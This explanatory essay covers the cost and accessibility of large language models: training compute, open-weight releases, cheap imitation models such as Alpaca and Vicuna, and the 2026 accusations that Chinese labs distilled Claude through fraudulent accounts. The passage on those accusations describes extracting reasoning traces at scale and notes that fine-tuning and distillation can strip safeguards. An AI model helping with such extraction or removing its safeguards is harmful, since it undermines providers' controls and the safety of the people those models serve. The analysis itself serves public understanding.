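# Democratising large language models: what cheaper alignment and adaptation make accessible, and the risks that follow

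## The access argument and the stages of making a language model

"Democratising" artificial intelligence usually means making it available to people who could never have afforded to build it. Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, and training a competitive one from scratch still costs millions of dollars. Since 2023, though, people have been able to download models that somebody else paid to train, and the cheapest projects have turned such a model into a passable assistant for a few hundred dollars. Many have concluded from this that a small team can now have a system close to the best. That conclusion combines several claims, some much better supported than others, and readers need to know a little about how developers make a language model to separate them.

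### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It takes in a passage, computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the program multiplies its input by to make a prediction. An "8B" model has 8 billion parameters, and training adjusts them.

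Developers make a language model in two broad stages, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 family, describes both. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text. A formula called the loss measures how far each prediction fell short of the token that actually followed, and the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

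Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, typically requests paired with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers labelled to show which is better, and shifts the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training that makes a model follow instructions and people's preferences is called alignment, though the word has broader meanings elsewhere. Alignment includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, which Meta also did at this stage for Llama 3.

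The stages overlap more than their names suggest. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps before post-training: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question-answering, then 50 to 100 billion tokens to get the model used to long documents. The middle step includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A base model may therefore already include a fair amount of work to make it useful, which anyone who downloads it gets for free.

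### What each stage costs

The usual rule of thumb for the cost of training goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so 2 arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The training procedure then has to work backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, so 4 more. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and for a whole run:

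C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N counts only these active parameters. The rule leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another across a passage, which is small when passages are short relative to the width of the network and grows as they get longer. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of 6, but adds a term for passage length.

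The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Estimating training compute as six times the product of these numbers gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reports.

Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens, a decent-sized collection of example conversations, needs 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 1.5 million times less. The size of the model cancels out of that ratio, which is 15 trillion tokens divided by 10 million.

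The Olmo figures allow an estimate of the cost in dollars. By the rule, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, count about 1.05 million GPU-hours for that run, on Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs). One H100 therefore performs roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, and Ettinger and colleagues price that hour at $2. At that rate, pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $1.4 million, while the fine-tuning would take half an hour on one H100 and cost $1.

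A dollar of computing isn't enough to make a good assistant, though, because serious developers fine-tune on far more than ten million tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports 3.4 billion tokens for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, and 45.4 billion for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Even 45.4 billion tokens would take only about $4,400 of computing for an 8-billion-parameter model. Memory can be a bigger obstacle than computation. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that fully fine-tuning the largest Llama 3.1 model takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about 41 H100s, even with very few examples.

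Reinforcement learning is a larger exception to this pattern. The model has to generate attempts before they can be scored, and 6 × N × D counts only the tokens it then trains on. Morrison and colleagues report the GPU-hours used for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The base shared by its two finished versions took 1,120,912 GPU-hours, including a round of fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The ordinary assistant took another 7,128 GPU-hours (0.6% of the base), and the reasoning version took another 96,561 (8.6%). The reasoning version's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and generating them used 87% of the energy of its separate post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, the separate post-training would cost about $14,000 for the assistant and $193,000 for the reasoning version.

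All of these figures cover only the final, successful run. Of the 8.34 million GPU-hours that the institute used to train the Olmo 3 family, 82% went on experiments, comparisons of settings and failed runs, and the share was above 91% in every post-training stage. Generating training data took a further 4.9 million GPU-hours on slower AMD chips. Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate by Denain and Wu, based on financial disclosures, that final runs make up only 10 to 23% of research computing at three large AI companies. Adaptation is therefore not cheap for a team that has to find its own recipe. A team that copies a published recipe, on a model for which it works, needs an amount of computing much closer to that of the final run alone, and the institute publishes its recipes partly so that people can do this.

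### The argument in premises

With the stages in view, the optimistic conclusion comes apart into something like this:

1. Strong base weights are free to download.
2. Adapting them is cheap.
3. Adaptation supplies most of what separates a base model from a frontier product, the frontier being the most capable models of the day.
4. So small teams can have frontier-level systems.

Hardly anyone states the access argument so baldly, but *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (Stanley, 2025) comes fairly close. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, saw the ability to train models "spreading outward" from a few giant firms. One reason he gave was that bigger base models no longer brought worthwhile gains. This was a judgement about GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as of August 2025, and the access argument does not depend on it. His other reason was that post-training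 mattered more and more and was technically easier to do. He also reports the view of Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute, that the cost of post-training was growing quickly, into the tens of millions of dollars. Stanley answers that many organisations can spend that much, which is true, but those organisations are not small teams.

### What a free download gives

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, though its training data and code may stay secret. Examples include Llama 3 and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ettinger and colleagues reserve the term "fully open" for releases like Olmo 3, which also include the data, code and intermediate versions. A closed model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, stays on its developer's machines, and customers send it text and get text back.

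The practical difference is who controls the running model. The provider of a closed model can monitor requests, limit their number, filter the answers and block a customer who misuses the service. It can also change the model without notice. Somebody who has downloaded the weights can keep the same version indefinitely and train it on private data without showing that data to anyone. The developer can neither see what they do with the model nor take it back. The categories overlap a little, because some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, and fine-tuning can weaken safeguards whether the model is open or closed.

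Models that are free to download can still come with customised licences, as do all four models that Solaiman and colleagues compare, two open-weight and two closed. Developers also sometimes release a finished model without its base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba never released the base version of Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open-weight models of its size in 2025, so anyone who adapts it has to start from Alibaba's post-training.

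Access also depends on what a person can do with the files. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish a model that is available from one that is accessible, and break access into resourcing (hardware, hosting, the price of each answer), technical usability (interfaces, tools, the skill needed to run the model) and utility (whether its abilities are useful to the person who has it). An open-weight model can do badly on all three. In early 2025, running the largest Llama 3.1 took at least eight H100s, about $200,000 of chips, while using GPT-4 took only an account and an ordinary computer. Meta's list of eight languages for Llama 3.1 did not include Swahili, but OpenAI's list for GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was therefore more accessible to a Swahili-speaking teacher with a laptop, even though it was closed.

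### How much adaptation supplies

The argument depends most on its third premise. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) give it the best early support in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed improvements that developers had made to existing models, such as teaching them to use tools, prompting them better, or having them produce several answers and choosing among these. To compare these methods, they estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same gain on a benchmark. Most of the improvements were equivalent to using more than five times as much training computation, and some to more than twenty times as much. Fine-tuning typically took under 1% of the computation used in the original training.

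A factor of five is a large gain for 1%, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 53 times the computation of the 8-billion-parameter example above, so one such improvement would not close that gap. Several might if their effects add up, which a survey of separate results cannot establish. In Meta's benchmark results, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9 on MATH against 73.8 for the largest model, and 32.8 against 51.1 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The smaller model had also gone through post-training, with some help from the largest, so a good deal of the difference between the two products came from the size of the model and its pretraining.

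Olmo offers some evidence on the other side. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the previous generation's 32-billion-parameter instruction model scored 4.6. Olmo 3.1 Think, which is the same size and trained to reason at length, scored 80.6. The institute also improved the base model between the two, so post-training doesn't explain the whole gain, but a gain that large without an increase in size would have seemed implausible in 2023. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts, the score fell from 37.2 to 30.9. These two results don't establish a general rule, but they suggest that post-training can greatly improve a given base model's reasoning and do much less for its recall.

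Even if the third premise were completely true, the conclusion would not follow, because frontier companies also adapt their models, with more money and usually from a better base model.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out a general form of this objection. They start from the fact that training to a fixed standard keeps getting cheaper. Reaching 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips give more operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Write i for the money that somebody spends on training, f_h for what the chips of the day turn it into, and f_a for what the algorithms of the day make of that. The performance p of the model is then

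p = f_a(f_h(i))

and because both functions rise over time, so does p for any given i.

The improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that the same money buys better performance, which applies to everybody, including the richest. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, and some ability X that requires a certain level of performance. The large investor gets X first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has X, the large investor has gone well beyond it. The leaders' budgets have also grown fastest, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, which puts the followers further behind.

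In the basic model, people can use only the language models they train themselves, and the access argument depends on this being false. Pilz and colleagues drop the assumption later in the paper and grant that a release of weights lets others get past the investment barrier. If their notation is extended to this case, a team that downloads a model gets the performance that the releasing company's budget bought, plus whatever its own adaptation adds. Its distance from the frontier is then whatever the leaders have gained since that model's training and whatever they never released, rather than the difference in budgets. The size of this gap is an empirical question, and it is usually measured by the lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model matching it. One version of the conclusion therefore survives the objection: small teams will reach the frontier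 level of some past date, but to reach the current level they depend on a rich company's decision to give away something close to its best.

How much being behind matters depends on the use. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases, where a better model adds little. But in trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a small lead can be worth a great deal.

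Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) go further in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, replying that the lead itself will shrink. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as computation to the power of −0.05, so ten times the computation lowers it by about 11%. Gundlach and colleagues argue that, with returns like these, even a company that expands its training exponentially faster than others will end up with little advantage, and "meek" models with small budgets will approach the best. They assume that the objective remains next-token prediction and that loss is a fair proxy for ability, and they give several reasons for the second assumption.

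A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), shows that whether a gap between models closes depends on how it is measured. Accuracy on a benchmark cannot exceed 100%, so gaps in accuracy must eventually close, however fast the leader improves. Gaps need not close on a measure without a ceiling, such as the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. The paper also raises a case that the older debate mostly left out, in which one party has a fast-growing budget for running its model and uses it to do more work at the same quality per task. That party's economic lead could grow while the benchmark scores converge. So if both models score near a test's maximum, a claim that the cheap one has "reached 95% of" the expensive one is weak evidence that the gap between them is small.

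### What "democratising" can mean

So far "democratising" has meant cheap access to capable models. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that AI companies use the word in four ways. Democratising use means letting more people use AI systems. Democratising development means letting more people help design, build and examine them. Democratising profits means spreading AI companies' earnings more widely, for example through taxes or a promise to give away windfall earnings. The benefits people get from using the systems, such as a poem or medical advice, belong under use. Democratising governance means giving people affected by AI a say in decisions about it, including who may use, build or share which systems.

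These can conflict. If the public wanted to keep a system from being widely available, respecting that wish would serve governance but hold back development. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug discovery tool, which few people need and a chemist could use to find poisons. A small group could run it under controls while everyone gets the medicines. They put governance first because, they argue, wider access is good only to the extent that it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. They recommend that anyone who only means "available to everyone" say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratisation".

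Researchers have mostly not followed the advice. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how papers on language technology and machine learning use the word, and found that 59% did not state what would bring democratisation about and 75% did not state its goal. The stated goals were mainly more access and use, particularly without expertise. Work on the governance sense has developed separately. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale for how far an organisation has handed decisions about AI to democratic processes, and counts Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written set of principles as first steps.

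The projects that people cite for the access argument, from a chatbot that cost a few hundred dollars in 2023 to the open-weight models of 2026, are evidence mainly about development. They can show what an adaptation cost, how much it relied on somebody else's pretraining, how well the result performed and whether an outsider could repeat the work. They are also evidence about use, if hardware, skill and language are considered along with the licence. They are almost no evidence about profits, because the cost of training a model does not show who earns from it afterwards. Cheap training also gives the public no say over a model's release, which is normally decided by the company that paid for the pretraining. Meta planned to decide case by case who could have the weights of its first LLaMA model in 2023, but somebody leaked them within about a week.

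## Learning from a stronger model's answers: Alpaca in 2023 and the distillation dispute of 2026

Alpaca, a chatbot that a Stanford group announced in March 2023, is probably the best-known evidence that a few hundred dollars can buy a good assistant. The group wanted an instruction-following model that academics could afford to study. Meta had just given researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models, but the group still needed a large set of requests with good answers. They got an OpenAI model to write one (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*).

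### Two chatbots for under a thousand dollars

Alpaca's developers began with 175 requests written by people, each with an answer. They gave these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples and had it produce more, until they had 52,000 distinct requests with answers. OpenAI charged less than $500 for this. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the whole set, which took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors and cost less than $100 at cloud prices.

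The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They warned that the test was limited and that Alpaca seemed to make things up often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which has not been the capital since 1974.

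Vicuna followed later that month from LMSYS, a team of students and academics at Berkeley and four other institutions. *Vicuna* (2023) describes fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT, so the team paid nothing for ChatGPT's answers. Training took a day on eight A100s. It cost about $300 because the team rented spare cloud capacity at a discount, and would otherwise have cost around $1,000.

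Neither price includes training the base model. Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24 GPU-hours, while LMSYS estimates that pretraining the same LLaMA model took 82,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost up to $340,000 at the rate the Stanford group paid. Meta paid for that pretraining, and OpenAI paid for the two teacher models, whose cost is unknown.

LMSYS said that its Vicuna model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, a figure that became much better known than the method behind it. The team used GPT-4 to generate 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, coding and mathematics. For each question, they then had GPT-4 compare Vicuna's answer with another model's and score both out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, which was 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

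The other totals show that the percentage means little. Vicuna scored 704 when GPT-4 graded its answers beside Alpaca's and 638 beside ChatGPT's, so its score depended on which model it was compared with. LLaMA without fine-tuning, which is barely usable as an assistant, still got 74% of Vicuna's total, so a score of 92% leaves room for a large difference in ability.

### What a student can get from a teacher

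Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher respond to them, and trains the student to predict the responses token by token. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the teacher model generated the responses. How much the student can learn depends on what the teacher's output includes.

Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on sampled answers, the text that the teacher produced. The teacher had a probability for every possible next token at each position, but the student's training data contains only the token that was sampled. If the student gives that token probability q, the loss at that position is −log q, which shrinks as q approaches 1.

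A reasoning trace is the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The student trains on the trace in the same way as on an answer, but can also learn from the intermediate steps. A hard problem may take thousands of tokens of working and end in a three-digit answer, from which the student could learn little on its own.

In the original, technical sense of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's full output probabilities. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, the loss at each position is

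−Σ p(v) log q(v)

summed over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that the teacher, continuing "The capital of Tanzania is", gives "Dodoma" 90% and "Dar" 8%. A sampled answer will usually show the student only "Dodoma". The full probabilities also show it that "Dar" was the runner-up and that the teacher considered almost nothing else, which it could otherwise learn only from a large number of samples.

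Customers of a paid service can usually get only sampled answers. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that distillation in the technical sense isn't possible through such services, because they don't expose the necessary information. Providers also tend to hide reasoning traces. Google stopped showing users Gemini's traces, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. Customers can still try to get a closed model to write out its reasoning, and this became part of the dispute in 2026. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher has its answers, traces and probabilities.

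### Why the raters were impressed

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) contains some of the strongest criticism of cheap imitation. Several of the researchers had been on the Berkeley team that built Koala, another chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers. To test what such models had learned, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of this data was ShareGPT conversations, with some answers from a research collection and public Discord servers.

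About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, which the researchers say surprised them.

The results were very different on the standard benchmarks the team used, which were MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), HumanEval (programming problems) and Natural Questions (questions about facts found on Wikipedia). More imitation data brought little improvement on any of them and sometimes lowered the scores. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31.

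The models had mostly learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the version trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, nearly matching the 83% agreement between two separate answers from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues show one answer about a machine learning method that has the same overview, list and summary as ChatGPT's, but every technical statement in it is wrong. A rater without the right training would have to look up every statement to check it. The team had also removed coding questions from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the raters never saw the models attempt a task where a wrong answer fails to run.

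They explain the flat scores by arguing that fine-tuning mainly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. A general collection of chats is about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, and very few of its conversations will contain the facts needed for a given test. Training on these chats may even do harm, because a student model trained to answer confidently beyond its knowledge learns to guess. Using a larger base model improved the results much more than adding imitation data did.

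One experiment went the other way, and I think the paper's title undersells it.

When the team trained the 13-billion-parameter model only on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. The model could therefore learn one narrow skill by imitation, although imitating everything at once had not worked. Gudibande and colleagues add that better data collection, or reinforcement learning from the teacher's judgements, might have changed their results.

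### A thousand examples and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In the same month, a team mostly at Meta came to a similar view of pretraining without using a teacher model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took most of the examples from popular posts on sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote 200 themselves. On 300 prompts, raters found LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. LIMA also outperformed a version of Alpaca that the team had trained from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

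"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used its results to argue for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough. In the paper's experiments with a smaller LLaMA, varied prompts and well-filtered answers did help more than a larger number of examples.

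The 43% is somewhat suspect because it includes ties and comes from the kind of crowd rating that had overrated the imitation models. LIMA is good evidence that a strong base model needs little data to become a pleasant assistant, but much weaker evidence on whether more post-training would have made the model better at mathematics. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the related objection that results like these show superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but leave open how much of alignment is superficial.

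Part of the trouble is that "knowledge" and "abilities" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T

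The program includes any examples, prompts or extra parameters needed to adapt the model. On this reading, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but the length of any working program is an upper bound.

The team tried this on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, with three open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some of the tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough to adapt a model to strong performance, which supports Zhou and colleagues. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. So the base model may in some sense contain the ability, while post-training makes it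 much more usable.

The measure also includes only the length of the finished program and excludes the work of finding it. This matters for a small team because, as with Olmo 3, most of the cost may lie in the experiments. Distillation is one way to copy their result.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying abilities from its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had gained access through resellers who ran large networks of accounts.

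MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000, about 1% of the total. According to Anthropic, MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at coding and at using software tools over long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Moonshot sought similar skills, along with data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers for reinforcement learning.

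Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check any of this, because the post describes the evidence without reproducing it. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and used the same post to argue for American export controls on chips.

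Two days later, neither Moonshot nor MiniMax had formally responded, according to *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*, an article on the site of the online broker Tiger Brokers. The dispute resumed in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American models. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's newer model Fable. Moonshot had still not replied publicly.

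China's Ministry of Commerce replied in a statement that Georgetown University's CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said that the accusations had no evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research.

The Russian news site The Insider (2026) reported that users had shared a screenshot of K3 introducing itself as Claude, and that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had found that it did so in a significant share of answers. A model trained on another's text picks up such phrases, so this is a fair sign that K3's training data included text from Claude. It doesn't show how much there was, how much it improved the model, or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately. Moonshot could have collected it by accident, because Claude's answers circulate on the web, as ChatGPT's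 did when the Vicuna team collected its training data.

In a statement Anthropic published in late July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch. He said it could bring the Chinese frontier "to within a few months of the US frontier", but not level with it or past it.

### How much of the progress distillation explains

Lambert has been the most detailed sceptic, although there is some tension in his position. A week before Anthropic's accusation, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that constant distillation from closed models probably explained much of how open models kept up. After the accusation, he wrote that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in what the Chinese companies could do in post-training. In both pieces he argued that reinforcement learning was making distillation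 matter less.

He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have had any real effect on its next model. For the other two companies, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, several times what the Allen Institute used to fine-tune Olmo 3. He accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model. But researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher model's answers, so working out how to use the data is a research problem.

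The argument about reinforcement learning is stronger. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them is most of the cost. A company can't buy these attempts from Anthropic, so it needs its own chips and engineering however many of Claude's answers it has collected. After K3 came out, Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today* that distilled answers are the start of a long process. The developer uses them for the first round of fine-tuning, then generates and filters more data and does a great deal of reinforcement learning. He thought distillation was most useful when a company enters a field where it is far behind, and gave a research physics benchmark as an example. He also doubted that Fable had influenced K3 at all, because the two were released so close together. Hamit reports that other experts share this doubt, and Shen (2026) reports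 in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

Lambert also has a stake, because he builds and advocates for open models. An experiment would settle the question if it trained the same base model twice, with and without the closed model's answers, and put both versions through the same reinforcement learning. None of the parties has published one. Amodei and Lambert both expect the followers to stay behind the leaders, but they disagree about how far behind the followers would be without distillation. On the public evidence, some of these companies likely trained on Claude's answers, but nobody outside them can say how many months this saved.

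### What changed after 2023

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley called imitating a stronger model a false promise, but they also named two ways to close the gap, using far more imitation data or starting from a better base model. By 2026 the leading followers had both, which helps explain why the technique had become a matter for sanctions.

LLaMA 13B was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 a year later. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. If fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, there is much more to bring out in the newer models. Lambert's estimate of the data for Moonshot and MiniMax is also at least a thousand times the 150 million tokens in the largest Berkeley experiment.

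The kind of data had also changed. *Lecture 7* of the online textbook RLHF Book compares fine-tuning datasets. Alpaca's had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per prompt. Tülu 3, from 2024, had about a million prompts and 500 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, had only slightly more prompts than Tülu 3 but about 8,300 tokens per prompt. Nearly all the growth in total tokens between those two came from longer answers, which include the reasoning steps. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 in 2025 are the best-known product of this kind of data.

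Imitating a writing style did little for LLaMA's accuracy. The habit of working step by step and checking the result is also a kind of style, but it does make answers more accurate if the model has the underlying knowledge. This would explain why the superficial alignment hypothesis can be partly right despite the recent gains from post-training.

The choice of tasks also matters. A developer can run a program or check the answer to a mathematics problem, then discard the teacher's mistakes. Most of what people asked ChatGPT in 2023 could not be checked this way. The alleged campaigns also concentrated on a few skills, especially coding and tool use, which makes them more like the Berkeley experiment that succeeded than the ones that failed. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can also make a student model better than its teacher, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had expected the teacher's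 ability to roughly limit the student's.

### Access that depends on the leaders

Anyone who trains a model on a closed model's outputs is subject to the owner's terms. The Stanford group allowed only academic use of Alpaca, partly because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use and partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. Lambert notes that nobody has taken action against a small developer for breaking such terms. Small teams have been relying on providers not to enforce them, but a provider can start doing so.

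Anthropic's response to the campaigns shows how this could happen. It tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups because fraudulent users exploited these routes most. A small honest team would use the same routes to get access. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling access to its models altogether. According to the blog Interconnected, which is separate from Lambert's newsletter, an end to distillation would probably set some Chinese companies back only temporarily, and hurt the independent ones more than the big technology firms, which have their own data.

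Distillation is only one way that followers depend on leaders. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay for Epoch AI, observes that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power, and others could then replicate them. A follower that never prompted Claude would still benefit from knowing which ideas had worked.

A student model learns a stronger model's safeguards only to the extent that its training data contains them. The Berkeley models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. LIMA's training data had just 13 examples of refusal, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. This is plausible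 for a student that trains only on coding sessions, which would contain few refusals, though Anthropic's post reports no tests of the resulting models. A provider's filters and account bans are separate from its model, so they don't transfer at all. The Stanford group took down Alpaca's public demo partly because the group's own content filters were inadequate.

Open-weight models can avoid some of this dependence because their owners can't revoke access to downloaded copies. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling itself, then began fine-tuning it with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was lawful, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude would have prohibited using their answers in the same way. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have originally come from Claude.

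## Fine-tuning a large model on one graphics card: LoRA and QLoRA

Alpaca and Vicuna each took eight graphics cards to fine-tune, and both started from the smaller versions of LLaMA. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, and fine-tuning it in the ordinary way took even more hardware, mainly because of memory. Two methods, LoRA in 2021 and QLoRA in 2023, reduced the requirement to a single card.

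### Where the memory goes

In ordinary, or full, fine-tuning, every parameter can change, and the training program has to hold several numbers for each one. It holds the parameter itself, usually in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. It holds the parameter's gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in that parameter, in another 2 bytes. It also holds the optimiser state. Adam, the usual rule for turning gradients into updates, keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradients and one of their squares, typically at 4 bytes each. The total is

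2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 + 4 (optimiser state) = 12 bytes per parameter

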